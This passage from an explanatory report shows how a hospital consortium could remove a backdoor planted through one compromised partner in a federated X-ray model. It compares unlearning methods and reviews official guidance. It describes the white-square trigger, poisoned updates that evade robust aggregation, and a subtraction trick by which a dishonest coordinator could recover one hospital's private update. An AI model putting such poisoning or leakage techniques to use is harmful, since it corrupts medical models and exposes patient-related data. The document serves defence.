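Two of the approximate methods took longer than retraining and produced a less accurate model. FAUN took less than a third of the time retraining did, mainly because it starts from the poisoned model and the researchers gave it 50 rounds instead of 200. On harder tasks, it left slightly more of the backdoor than retraining did. The backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.2% to 1.3% with FAUN and 0.2% with retraining. On news articles, it fell from 44.2% to 2.7% with FAUN and 0.7% with retraining.

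FAUN averages each malicious partner's last ten updates and adjusts the average to do as much harm as possible on a small clean dataset. For ten rounds, the coordinator moves the model in the opposite direction while the honest partners continue to train. The honest partners then train for another 40 rounds without this step. In the paper's formulas, the removal step has the same sign as an ordinary update, so it would repeat the harmful change instead of reversing it. This may only be a notational error, but a consortium should check the code before using the method.

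*FedUP* (2025) removes a partner's influence by setting selected parameters to zero. This also removes some of what the model learned from the honest partners, so they need a few more training rounds to repair the model. The number of rounds is hard to estimate in advance.

Zhao and colleagues assume that the coordinator has identified every malicious partner. Any it has missed can send updates during recovery that keep the final model poisoned, as Wang, Liu and Ma (2025) show in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*. Retraining has the same weakness if the intruder at Hospital G has also reached Hospital H. The coordinator should therefore keep all its admission checks in place during recovery and treat any partner that shares systems or suppliers with Hospital G as suspect.

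For a medical model, full retraining is probably worth the extra time. The hospitals can use an older version in the meantime, so a quick repair matters less to them than to a service that must stay up to date. Whichever method they choose, if they have learned the trigger from Hospital G's archive, they can test the resulting model by adding the white square to clean X-rays of pneumonia patients.

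Voting makes removal much simpler. If each hospital has its own model, the consortium deletes Hospital G's and counts nine votes instead of ten. If each hospital belongs to just one group, only Hospital G's group has to retrain.

### If secure aggregation hid the updates

Secure aggregation also limits what the coordinator can do after a break-in. The log records that Hospital G took part in round 150, but not what it sent. The coordinator therefore can't reconstruct the model with Hospital G's update left out, and it can't use FAUN, which needs the malicious partner's recent updates.

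Hospital G could supply stored copies that match its commitments, unless the intruder has deleted them. Restoring an earlier model and retraining still works, because it requires only the old model and new sums from the nine honest hospitals.

However, repeating an old round without one hospital can expose that hospital's update. If the other nine hospitals restart from the same model and their software repeats its calculations exactly, the coordinator can subtract the new sum from the old one and recover what Hospital G sent. That may help the investigation, and Hospital G would probably agree to it. But a dishonest coordinator could raise a false alarm about Hospital C to learn its update in the same way. The hospitals should therefore decide together when to repeat a round this way, or use new random batches so that the two sums aren't comparable.

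### Official guidance

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning lists many of these measures, including robust aggregation, clipping, added noise, voting among models, and inspecting or repairing a model that may contain a backdoor. It warns that attackers can design updates to evade robust aggregation, and that clipping and noise usually reduce accuracy without fully stopping poisoned updates. It doesn't give a consortium a procedure for working out when a partner was compromised or choosing which model version to restore.

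In May 2025, the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI published *AI Data Security* with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to record where their data came from, use hashes and digital signatures to detect changes, restrict access, and process data on trusted infrastructure. To counter poisoning, it recommends screening training data for anomalies and combining the predictions of several models.

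Each of the ten hospitals could follow this advice for its own archive, which would make a break-in like Hospital G's less likely. But the guidance is mainly for organisations that can inspect the data they use. It mentions federated learning as a way to protect privacy, and doesn't explain how a coordinator should handle updates from a member with valid credentials whose data it can't see, or how to remove that member's influence later.
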